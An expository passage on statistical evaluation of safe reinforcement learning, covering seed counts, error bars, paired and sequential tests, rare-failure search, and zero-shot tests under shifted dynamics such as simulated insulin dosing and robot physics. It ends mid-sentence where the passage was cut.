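The number of training seeds matters when the claim is about a training method rather than a single trained policy. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the runs of one algorithm, PPO, failed. A study with three seeds would have a 34% chance of including none of those failures. They measured return, but a three-seed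 study would be just as likely to miss unsafe policies that a method produces in 30% of training runs.

If each of $S$ seeds runs on the same $T$ tasks, the variance of the overall mean is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}}{STn}.$$

This leaves out a term for different seeds failing on different tasks. In the invented example below, the standard deviation of cost is 4 between seeds, 10 between tasks and 20 between episodes.

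| Seeds | Tasks | Episodes per task and seed | Total episodes | Standard error of mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 3,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 3,000 | 1.7 |

Running ten times as many episodes on the same tasks hardly changes the standard error, while spreading the original 3,000 episodes over more tasks and seeds more than halves it. If the measured cost were 20 against a budget of 25, it would be under budget by 1.3 standard errors in the top row, which could easily be luck, and by 3 in the bottom row.

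### What an error bar covers

An error bar describes how much a result would change if researchers repeated one part of the experiment. The way they calculate the error bar determines which part.

| Error bar calculated over | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes or deployments on fixed tasks | Luck in running the same policy on the same tasks again | New tasks, new training runs |
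| Training seeds on fixed tasks | Luck in training the method again | New tasks |
| Tasks, for one trained policy | Luck in drawing other tasks from the same source | New training runs |

According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition without confidence intervals. Those intervals could be wide. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, ten episodes on a task leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and 100 episodes leave about 10.

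When reinforcement learning papers give error bars, these usually show variation across random seeds. The practice owes much to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where most papers had used three or five runs. Comparing median scores reliably took 50 to 100 runs, and some published rankings probably came from lucky seeds. They recommended a *stratified bootstrap*, which randomly resamples the runs within each game, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this many times and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

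This was a large improvement, but the games stay fixed, so the interval does not cover new tasks. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, states the same condition for its standard errors, which apply to the evaluated policies on the given set of tasks. To cover new tasks, a bootstrap has to resample whole tasks along with all their episodes. If no failures were observed, the zero-failure bound is the right tool instead, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros.

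Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. That makes sense for return, where a few extreme scores can dominate the average. For cost, it discards the highest values, which are the evidence that matters most. If a robot has zero cost on 80% of maps and a cost of 400 on the other 20%, its interquartile mean cost is zero.

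Three seeds also give a poor estimate of how much results vary between seeds. With normally distributed results, an error bar of one standard error on either side of the mean contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, and a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side. More seeds fix this, but, as Tanaka and Mahmood point out, the standard error then shrinks towards zero even if the policies vary as much as ever. An operator who installs one policy needs to know how bad a single training run can be, so papers should also report the cost incurred by each seed's policy.

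### Comparing two methods

Confirming a small difference in safety takes many tasks. Researchers need about 680 new tasks per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 15% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, if the methods are tested on different tasks.

Gläßer and colleagues tested two robots, Spot and Stretch, on opening doors and drawers in randomly arranged shelves. They ran 568 trials but used only six to eight arrangements per robot for each type of task. On the same arrangements, Spot opened drawers in 92.7% of trials and Stretch in 58.1%. But Spot's rate was only 65.0% on one subset of arrangements, and Stretch's was 70.7% on another. A small study that tested Spot on the first subset and Stretch on the second would have wrongly ranked Stretch higher.

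Running both methods on the same tasks helps, because a hard task then counts against both. If $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' average costs from task to task, the variance of the difference is about

$$\frac{2\big[(1-r)\,\sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{ep}}/n\big]}{T}.$$

When Gläßer and colleagues shared half the arrangements between the robots, the smallest difference they could reliably detect fell from 33 to 26 percentage points for doors and from 23 to 18 for drawers. Their model assumes $r = 1$ on shared tasks, which is optimistic for safety because a cautious policy and a bold one may fail on quite different maps, in which case pairing helps less.

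When each outcome is either safe or unsafe, a comparison of two methods depends only on the tasks where one method is safe and the other is not. If the methods are equally safe, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six such tasks to reach significance, and if there are exactly six, all must favour the same method. A study with ten tasks will often have fewer than six, in which case it cannot show that either method is safer.

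Published gains in robotics often lack this kind of support. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether published scores alone could prove that each claimed record was statistically significant. They could for 19.8% of claims on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, and for 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Most of the remaining claims could still be significant, but average scores don't show how often two policies succeeded on the same trials. The paired test needs that information, so papers should publish their full results. The test also treats the tasks as fixed, so even a significant gain applies only to the benchmark's own tasks.

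Safety papers tend to report many measures, and each one adds a chance of a lucky win. Four measures on five benchmarks give 20 comparisons. If the methods were identical and the comparisons independent, at least one comparison would reach significance at 5% in 64% of studies. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that lowers it to 0.25%, and reaching it would take ten disagreements in the same direction instead of six. Holm's method is less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one to each p-value after that, stopping at the first that fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison, so that a researcher cannot correct for only a favourable subset without disclosing it.

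A claim needs a correction for multiple tests when success on any one of them would support it, as with "Our method is better on at least one measure." The claim "Our method stays within the budget on every benchmark" needs no correction, because a single failure would make it false and extra tests make it harder to pass.

### When to stop testing

The figures of 59, 93, 124 and 153 tests given earlier hold only if researchers choose one of them in advance. If they instead start with 59 and extend to 93 after one failure, to 124 after a second and to 153 after a third, a policy with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 10.6% of the time, more than twice the stated error rate.

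*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in robot comparisons. The usual 10 to 60 trials often produce no clear winner, and the obvious next step is to run a few more. The paper's method, STEP, lets researchers check the results after every trial because it fixes in advance how much of the permitted error each check may use. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

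A later method, N-SCORE, works like a bet against the claim that the new policy is no better. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with a stake $X = 1$, run both policies, and update the stake after each pair of trials:

$$X \leftarrow X\,\big[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big].$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the trial. They stop and declare the new policy better if $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With $\xi = 0.5$ and scores of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, eight tasks in a row on which only the new policy was safe would be enough.

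Graded scores can considerably reduce the number of trials needed. In five simulated manipulation tasks, a fixed plan would have used 2,000 trials. STEP used 1,280 with success or failure as the score, and N-SCORE used 598 with partial credit. On hardware, the fixed plan would have used 500 trials, while STEP used 376 and N-SCORE used 286. For safety, the natural graded score is the cost, but average cost measures something different from the violation rate. In the earlier comparison of A-Lag and Safe AD, one method had the lower average cost but the higher violation rate.

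Both methods assume independent trials from the same source, so for a claim about new tasks, each step must draw a new task. Cycling through the same ten maps would again count episodes as tasks. In the 2026 paper's theorem, the 5% error rate bounds the probability that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better, but the proof supports only a bound on how often a policy that is no better would pass. These two probabilities can differ widely. If one new method in ten is a real improvement, and the test passes 80% of those and 5% of the others, then 36% of the methods that pass are no better than the old one.

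### Looking for rare failures

Random sampling requires very many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot controller that fails in about 0.036% of simulated runs. Finding one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and finding 100 takes about 280,000.

*Importance sampling* reduces the expense by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If $P$ is the true distribution of tasks and $Q$ is the one the researchers sample from, each failure on a task $z_i$ counts with weight $P(z_i)/Q(z_i)$:

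$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } z_i].$$

Suppose 1% of the wheeled robot's maps are crowded, meaning they have a hazard right beside the start. Researchers test 1,000 maps, half of them crowded, so each failure on a crowded map has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the robot fails on 50 crowded maps and no ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 maps would probably contain about one failure.

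The method depends on knowing which cases are likely to produce failures. Researchers can learn this during testing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of language models, repeatedly shifts $Q$ towards the cases that have produced failures so far. It also mixes in some cases from $P$, because any failure in a region that $Q$ almost never samples would get a very large weight. Even with this precaution, regions that look safe remain uncertain. In the example, 500 ordinary maps without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.6% on such maps, several times the estimated total failure rate.

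*Adversarial search* drops the correction and looks for a task on which the policy fails, for instance by moving a hazard a little at a time in whichever direction raises the cost. One reproducible failure, on a task that some policy could complete safely, refutes the claim that the policy is safe on every task in the family, but it does not show how common such failures are. A search that finds 50 maps on which the policy fails may have found most such maps or a tiny fraction of them, and a longer search would have found more. A policy with 50 known failures may even be safer in ordinary use than one with five, if its failures are all on tasks that rarely arise.

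A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the search may be weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that results from adversaries that learn to disturb a policy depend strongly on how researchers tune the adversaries. Researchers who report an unsuccessful search should therefore run the same search on a policy with known failures, to show that it can find them. If researchers retrain the policy they are evaluating on failures from the search, they need new tasks for the final test.

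### Tasks outside the sampled distribution

All of these intervals assume that the test tasks are a random sample from the population in the claim. When researchers pick a few tasks by hand, as with the three held-out road layouts described earlier, there is no sampling process for an interval to describe. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) avoids this problem by defining a distribution over real environments, which can include the objects, the lighting and the positions of things. It then aims to find an interval for the policy's average performance over that distribution. Gläßer and colleagues also publish their generator, so another laboratory can draw new shelves from it.

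Even a large random sample of tasks supports claims only about the distribution it was drawn from. Jiang and colleagues showed this on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm carries out chains of five instructions. The official test always starts the blocks in the same poses, although their starting poses varied within a range during training. When they drew new instruction chains from the official generator, the average number of completed instructions changed by at most 0.11. When they varied the block poses within the training range, one policy's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14. An interval calculated from the official test would have covered the results with new instruction chains but missed the much larger drop with new poses.

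The wheeled robot's 299 dry-floor maps without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1% on dry floors from the same generator. If 10% of the floors it meets in use are wet, its overall failure rate could still be as high as 10.9%, because it might fail on every wet floor. Testing another 10,000 dry maps would lower that limit only to about 10%.

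## Zero-shot tests with changed dynamics

The wheeled robot may detect that a floor is slippery only when it tries to brake. Similarly, two patients with the same glucose reading can respond very differently to the same dose of insulin, so the reading alone doesn't predict the response. A policy can leave a margin for such differences in advance or infer them from experience, or a shield can correct the policy's mistakes.

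### One training patient per age group

The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues tests policies on new dynamics that their training did nothing to prepare them for. Its simulator belongs to the UVA/Padova family of models, which use differential equations to describe how meals and insulin change blood glucose. The 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one.

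Every five simulated minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal or both. It observes 14 quantities, including the latest glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the size of the next scheduled meal, but it does not observe the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rates. Even without a shield, the simulator rejects some bad recommendations, such as insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

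The study compares eight algorithms. CPO is constrained policy optimisation, and PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO are Lagrangian methods. FOCOPS solves a simpler version of CPO's problem, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. CUP and PCPO improve the policy first, then move it back towards satisfying the constraint.

Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each combination of algorithm, diabetes type and age group. They trained each policy on a single patient for 5 million steps, in one-day episodes, and repeated the training with three seeds. They then ran each policy without adaptation on the other nine patients in the same age group, for seven simulated days. Their main measure is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also report a risk index, which rises when glucose is too low or too high.

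| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
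| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on the new patients (ten points is 2.4 hours a day). All seven met the study's two clinical targets on the training patients, a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5, but none met either target on the new patients. In every diabetes type, all seven had more low-glucose events than high-glucose events, and low glucose is the more dangerous of the two. PCPO had almost no generalisation gap, but only because it controlled glucose badly in both groups of patients.

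### How much of the gap is failed transfer

Although the test episodes lasted seven days instead of one, the comparison in the table probably isolates the effect of changing patients on the drop in performance. Kwon and colleagues state in an appendix that they also tested the training patients over seven days. The effect of the longer episodes is still unknown because there are no one-day scores to compare with.

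A more serious possibility is that the new patients are harder to control. All eight algorithms trained on the same patients, and if those patients were easy, every competent algorithm would show a drop, so agreement between seven algorithms doesn't rule this out. Rotating the training patient would help, because each patient would then count equally often on both sides of the comparison. Training a policy directly on each test patient would show how well that patient can be controlled.

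The constraint also changed between training and test. During training, the algorithms had a limit of 100 on a cost that combines several kinds of glucose risk, but the test scores are clinical measures. This is a sensible choice, because clinical measures matter more to a patient than an invented cost. However, the results show only that good clinical control failed to carry over, not how often the policies exceeded their cost limit. The averages also do not show how individual patients fared, and even a perfect score on nine patients would not rule out unsafe control for many others in the wider population.

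Kwon and colleagues describe the gap as a structural limitation of enforcing constraints during training. Their experiment can't support such a general conclusion, because a policy trained on one patient has no range of patients to interpolate within, so every new patient is an extrapolation. They argue that using a single training patient prevents the agent from memorising many physiologies and forces it to learn general dynamics. The opposite seems more likely, since nothing in training on one insulin sensitivity teaches the policy to allow for others. Their other reason for using one patient, that real data on individual patients are scarce, is better. But with 30 virtual patients available, they could have trained on one, three and six patients in each age group and tested on the rest, to see how quickly the gap closes.

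More varied training may not be enough to close the gap. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained six safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robots, either with fixed physics or with gravity, friction and other properties that changed every episode. The algorithms received the new values each time. For a simple robot called Point, the varied physics still reduced the total return from 25.87 to 16.49 and raised the cost from 18.0 to 38.41. These figures come from training, so they don't directly measure performance under unseen physics, but they show that constrained algorithms can struggle with a range of dynamics even when they receive the relevant values.

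### Adding a predictive shield

In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues respond to the gap with a shield that forecasts glucose. The policy's parameters stay fixed. At each decision, the shield works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it favours a rescue meal, for example 15 grams of carbohydrate, and suppresses insulin. This step uses no forecast.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts and relies on the policy, because small prediction errors in this range can trigger repeated, unnecessary corrections.
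3. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair.
4. It makes a pair less likely if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is itself below 180.
5. If it flags no pair, the forecasts change nothing.

The shield lowers an action's probability by subtracting 5, 10 or 15 from its logarithm and then rescaling. The smallest penalty makes an action about 150 times less likely relative to an unpenalised one, and none of the penalties makes it impossible. Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty for each algorithm on a "validation split". They don't say which patients were in it, so it is unclear whether it included test patients.

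The table shows the percentage-point change from adding the shield, for new patients only. *Variability* is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, and lower is better.

| Algorithm | Type 1: time in range | Type 1: variability | Type 2, pump: time in range | Type 2, pump: variability | Type 2, no pump: time in range | Type 2, no pump: variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.70 | −2.56 | +13.54 | −6.68 | +5.17 | −2.83 |
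| CUP | −0.22 | −0.72 | +4.22 | +0.53 | +3.66 | −3.85 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | −4.26 | +3.48 | −0.40 | +5.44 | −1.53 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | −1.16 | +7.96 | +0.04 | +11.80 | −7.28 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.05 | −3.21 | +14.15 | −5.50 | +4.46 | +4.39 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | −3.92 | +12.73 | −0.75 | +0.93 | +4.95 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.79 | −0.35 | +4.13 | −0.75 | +0.67 | +5.49 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | −3.58 | +2.00 | −0.09 | +2.92 | −0.49 |

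Time in range improved in 22 of the 24 combinations. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract come from type 2 patients with pumps, and most other gains are much smaller. For type 1, the paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points, but the eight entries average 4.5. The 6.08 figure is close to the average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms for which time in range fell slightly.

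The average results met both targets, 80% time in range and a risk index of 5, in two of the 24 combinations without the shield and in 14 with it. That is a large improvement, but ten combinations still fail, so the abstract's phrase "restores safety" is too strong.

Variability rose by 4 to 6 points for three algorithms on type 2 patients without pumps. Kwon and colleagues think the rescue meals caused this, because a meal given to stop glucose falling makes it rise quickly. Their event rates fit this explanation. With the shield, PPO-Lag's rate of low-glucose events in this group fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. That trade-off may well be right clinically, but a reader who saw only time in range would miss it.

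They also tested a shield with fixed rules, which needs less computation and resembles the safety features of commercial pumps. For CPO on type 1 patients, it reduced low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, compared with 5.5% for the predictive shield. But it raised high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, while the predictive shield lowered them to 0.2%. The predictive shield is better on the overall risk index, though the fixed rules would be the better choice for someone who cared only about preventing low glucose.

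Some of the numbers should be treated with caution. Kwon and colleagues later varied how often patients follow recommendations, and at full compliance CPO's average gain was 3.5 points, less than half the 7.8 implied by the table above. CRPO had the largest gain among type 2 patients without pumps, but its reported standard deviation there is exactly zero. Three separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so the figure may come from a single run.

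### Policy or shield

The policy did not generalise well by itself. Adding the shield improved the combined system but not the policy. Among the seven competent algorithms, the shield triggered on 28% to 34% of decisions, so it intervened often.

Even with the shield, PCPO's time in range was only between 35% and 45%. The shield reweights the actions a policy proposes, so it can't do much when most of them are poor. The good results therefore needed both a competent policy and the shield.

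It is less certain that the forecasts produced the gain. When glucose is between 70 and 180, the shield also discourages all but the two lowest insulin settings, whatever the forecast. That cap could prevent many overdoses, which were a likely cause of the low-glucose events. The comparisons switch the whole shield on or off, so they don't separate the effect of the cap from that of the forecasts. Running the cap alone would be an easy way to show whether the forecasts contributed.

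The forecasts also depend on data from the patient under test. The predictor learns a set of typical glucose trajectories in advance, then uses least squares to find the mixture that best fits the patient's record. Until the predictor has enough history to make forecasts, the shield uses only its fixed rules. The complete system therefore adapts to each patient, and only the policy is zero-shot.

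The source of the predictor's training data matters even more. Kwon and colleagues collected 15 days of simulated glucose data for each age group to train the predictor and another 5 days to evaluate it, but they don't say which patients the data came from. Predicting a held-out day for a patient in the training data is much easier than predicting for a new patient. Their later analysis of the predictor covers all 90 combinations of patient and diabetes type in the population, so the test patients, 2 to 10, supplied data for at least some of its evaluation. If they also supplied training data, they were not new to the shield.

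Fitting the predictor to each patient reduced its error by 1% to 10% compared with using average weights for each diabetes type. Most of its accuracy therefore came from what it had learned in advance. In that experiment, on what Kwon and colleagues call the unseen test set, the mean absolute error ranged from about 8 for some groups to 30 for children with type 1 diabetes. It was 2.8 mg/dL in the paper's main evaluation. If the units are the same, the shield's margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit is too small for those children.

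With the shield, CPO reached a time in range of 95% on new type 2 patients with pumps, so good control of those patients was possible. At least in that group, the difficulty of treating the patients does not fully explain the unshielded policy's poor score.

### Changes that the robot has to infer

The adaptive-shielding study gives both the policy and the shield a way to respond to new physics. Kwon and colleagues trained several neural networks, called basis functions, on simulated robots with different physical properties. The predicted next state is a weighted sum of their outputs,

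$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t),$$

where $g_i$ are the basis functions and the weights $b_i$ come from a least-squares fit to the robot's recent movements. Suppose one basis function predicts that the robot will slide 0.2 metres when it brakes and another predicts 0.6 metres. If the robot slides 0.3 metres, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce the result. The policy receives these weights as an input, and the shield uses them to predict where each candidate action would lead.

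The shield also allows for prediction error. It uses *conformal prediction* to set a margin from the errors observed so far, aiming for later errors to exceed it only 2% of the time. An action passes if the predicted distance to every obstacle exceeds the safe distance by twice this margin, because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle could both be wrong. If no sampled action passes, the shield picks the one with the best predicted clearance.

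The system calculates the margin from errors, so it spends the first 100 steps of an episode collecting them and applies no margin, although this is when it has the least information about the new physics. The results should therefore report the violation rate for those 100 steps separately.

Kwon and colleagues tested two robots, Point and Car, on four tasks each. In the 2025 version, they multiplied physical properties such as gravity and damping by 0.25 to 1.75 in training, and by 0.1 to 0.25 or 1.75 to 2.5 in testing. A later version used 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in testing. Three of the four tasks also gained two extra hazards. They trained each method with three seeds and ran each policy for 100 test episodes, with new physical values in every episode.

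This design is stronger than the diabetes study's in two ways. The policies trained on a range of dynamics, and each test episode is a new draw, so the results don't depend on nine particular patients. The test values are also clearly outside the training range. However, pooling very low and very high values can hide a failure at one extreme, and with the extra hazards, a rise in cost might come from the new physics, the more crowded map or both.

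For the out-of-range test, the paper plots return against the share of unsafe steps but gives no table of violations. The full method has a fairly high return and a low rate of unsafe steps on all the tasks. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag had high returns but more violations, while CPO was safer but had lower returns. The proposed method's advantage is more impressive because it had to infer the physical values, while the competing methods were given the true ones. However, its predictor had already trained on a million steps of simulated data, in addition to the 2 million steps that every policy received.

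The method also adds a training penalty for actions with high expected cost. Results from the training conditions show that this penalty can matter more than the shield. On a task where the Point robot circles inside a boundary, PPO-Lag was unsafe on 13.4% of steps. The penalty alone lowered this to 2.2%, and adding the shield gave between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on how many actions it sampled. When the Car robot had to reach a goal, PPO-Lag was unsafe on 3.4% of steps, and the rate with both the penalty and the shield was between 3.4% and 3.8%. The cost limit in training was zero, but a rate of 2% means 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

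They also applied the same approach to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 14 hidden properties such as friction and the lengths of body parts. They scaled these properties by 0.7 to 1.3 in training, and by 0.4 to 0.7 or 1.3 to 1.6 in the test. The method again achieved a better trade-off between return and safety than RCPO, which had access to the true values. This supports the claim that the approach isn't limited to wheeled robots avoiding obstacles, though the shift is milder than in the other tests.

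### Preparing for the shift during training

A policy can also practise under conditions that imitate a change in dynamics. *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia et al., 2024) trains a guide policy in a controlled environment where safety violations are allowed. The guide gets no reward for reaching a goal, and a disturbance interferes with its actions. It then teaches a student policy in a new environment with unknown dynamics. The aim is to stay safe throughout the transfer, even under the worst dynamics considered.

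For the wheeled robot, a disturbance might weaken its brakes. At 1 metre per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot stops in 0.25 metres. If the disturbance can remove a quarter of the braking force, the robot needs 0.33 metres, so the guide learns to start braking earlier. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot would need 0.5 metres, and the guide would start braking too late. The size of the disturbance in training therefore limits the shifts the guide can handle. The kind of disturbance matters too, since training with weak brakes does not prepare the robot for a delay in its sensors.

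Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) write in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* that earlier work made this kind of transfer safe as long as the new environment preserved the dynamics relevant to safety. That condition excludes the wet floor, where the change in grip makes the robot unsafe. The three researchers report that their own policies are robust to changes in dynamics and safe after transfer.

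The guide's safety in the new environment is a zero-shot result, while the student's final safety comes after adaptation. Papers should therefore report violations before and after the student takes over separately.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the move from simulation to real robots. It starts from *domain randomisation*, a standard technique that trains one policy in many simulators with different physical properties. The usual version keeps the average cost across simulators within the budget. As with the ten maps described earlier, the average can be good even if the policy is dangerous in one simulator, and the real robot may resemble that one. The real robot may also differ from every simulator.

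SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the simulators disagree. For a given state and action, several of them each predict the next state, and the variance of their predictions, summed over the components of the state, gives a number $v(s,a)$. Training then uses the cost

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose a policy has a simulated cost of 20 per episode against a budget of 25. If the penalty adds 8, the total is 28, so the policy has to become safer or avoid situations where the simulators disagree. A four-legged robot illustrates why this might work, since the disagreement rises sharply at moments when it stumbles or flips over.

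The weakness is that simulators can agree and all be wrong. If they all leave out motor delay, for example, $v$ doesn't reflect the error. As and colleagues note that disagreement is an especially good guide when the real system is close to the simulated ones. A larger $\lambda$ adds caution, but it can also make the policy avoid useful actions that are safe. If engineers set $\lambda$ by watching violations on the real robot, the test on that robot is no longer zero-shot.

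SPiDR applies its penalty only during training and adds no shield to the finished system. If the robot then stays within its budget, that result comes from the policy itself, so it is easier to interpret than a result from either of the shielded systems.

### What hardware adds

As and colleagues trained SPiDR only in simulation, then tested it on two real robotic platforms. They report that it satisfied the safety constraints on both and clearly outperformed the competing methods in safety and performance. Their experiments also confirmed that ordinary domain randomisation can underestimate the real cost. They also ran tests in simulation on several benchmarks, including *Safety Gym*, training with one set of dynamics and testing with another.

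A simulated test can change only the properties that its designers included. When the adaptive-shielding study multiplies friction by 2.5, the robot still moves according to the same equations, with the same perfect timing. On a real robot, worn tyres, slow motors, falling battery voltage and uneven floor grip can affect the result even if nobody listed them in advance. A hardware trial can therefore expose failures that adding more simulated tasks would not.

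Two platforms are a very small sample, however many runs each one completes. Even if they were a random sample from a larger population, success on both would be compatible with failure on up to 78% of that population, by the formula given earlier for tests without failures. The result is good evidence that this kind of transfer is possible, but weak evidence about how often it succeeds.

Researchers can test a policy on more tasks with the same hardware by deliberately changing its dynamics. Combining four loads with five floor surfaces would give the wheeled robot 20 physical tasks. These wouldn't count as 20 independent robots, because they would share the same motors and sensors, but they would show which conditions leave no safety margin. The robot also needs a safe way to fail in such a test, such as painted hazards.

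There is no such easy option for diabetes, because a failed trial could injure a patient. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that use outside the simulator would require validation on real or hybrid clinical data and prospective clinical protocols. Their results so far are evidence about virtual patients modelled with one family of equations. They warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress in a real patient could make the shield's forecasts wrong.

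Researchers can also use limited hardware time to check the simulator. If the wheeled robot has an average cost of 20 on a simulated wet floor and 40 on the real floor it is meant to represent, its costs on 500 other simulated floors are probably too low as well. A study that reports such matched runs, with the same policy and conditions in both settings, gives readers some basis for judging how far to trust its larger simulated test.

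## Zero-shot tests with new cost limits and new instructions

An operator who cuts the cost budget from 25 to 10 can tell the wheeled robot the new limit, whereas the robot has to infer a change in the floor or leave a margin for it. A new budget should therefore be easier to handle than hidden physics, but the policy still has to adjust its caution correctly to an unfamiliar limit.

### A budget as an input

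The simplest approach adds the budget to what the policy observes. A robot with 60 sensor readings then receives 61 numbers, and training covers several budgets instead of one. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the aim as a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, d)$ that earns as much return as possible at each budget $d$ in a set $D$, subject to

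$$J_c\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot, d)\big) \le d \quad \text{for every } d \in D,$$

where $J_c$ is again the average cost per episode.

Other policies receive the remaining budget. One is the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which appeared in the earlier comparison of safety measures. After each step, the system subtracts the reward from the target return and the cost from the budget. If the budget is 25 and the robot has spent 7 steps in hazards, the policy receives 18, so it can become more careful partway through an episode.

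Since someone supplies the budget, a test at a new one is "zero-shot with the context given", in the terms used earlier.

### Sweeping the budget

A policy that is equally cautious at every cost limit can pass a test at a new limit without responding to it. To detect this, researchers can run the policy on the same maps at many limits, changing only the limit it is given, and check whether its cost and return change accordingly. Here are invented results for two versions of the wheeled robot.

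| Budget | Responsive policy: cost | Responsive policy: return | Cautious policy: cost | Cautious policy: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 25 | 22 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| 50 | 43 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 100 | 58 | 21 | 9 | 11 |

A test at a cost limit of 10 would show little difference between the cautious policy and the responsive one. At a limit of 5, the cautious policy exceeds the limit, and at limits of 25 and above it earns less return than the limit allows. The responsive policy's cost levels off at 58, which is not a failure if even the fastest routes have a cost no higher than that.

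It isn't enough for cost to rise with the limit, because a policy whose cost is always 1.2 times the limit would pass that test while violating every limit. Return should also rise with cost, since otherwise the policy takes more risk without performing better.

Researchers should report results for the tightest cost limits separately. Loose limits are easy to meet, so an average over all the limits tested can look good even if the policy fails at limits of 5 and 10.

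### Three budgets for collecting data

Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), introduced by Yao and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to learn, by trial and error, a policy that takes the cost limit as an input. In the main experiment, robots collected data at cost limits of only 20, 40 and 60.

The first part learns to predict the future reward and cost of each action at any budget. It assumes that each prediction splits into two factors,

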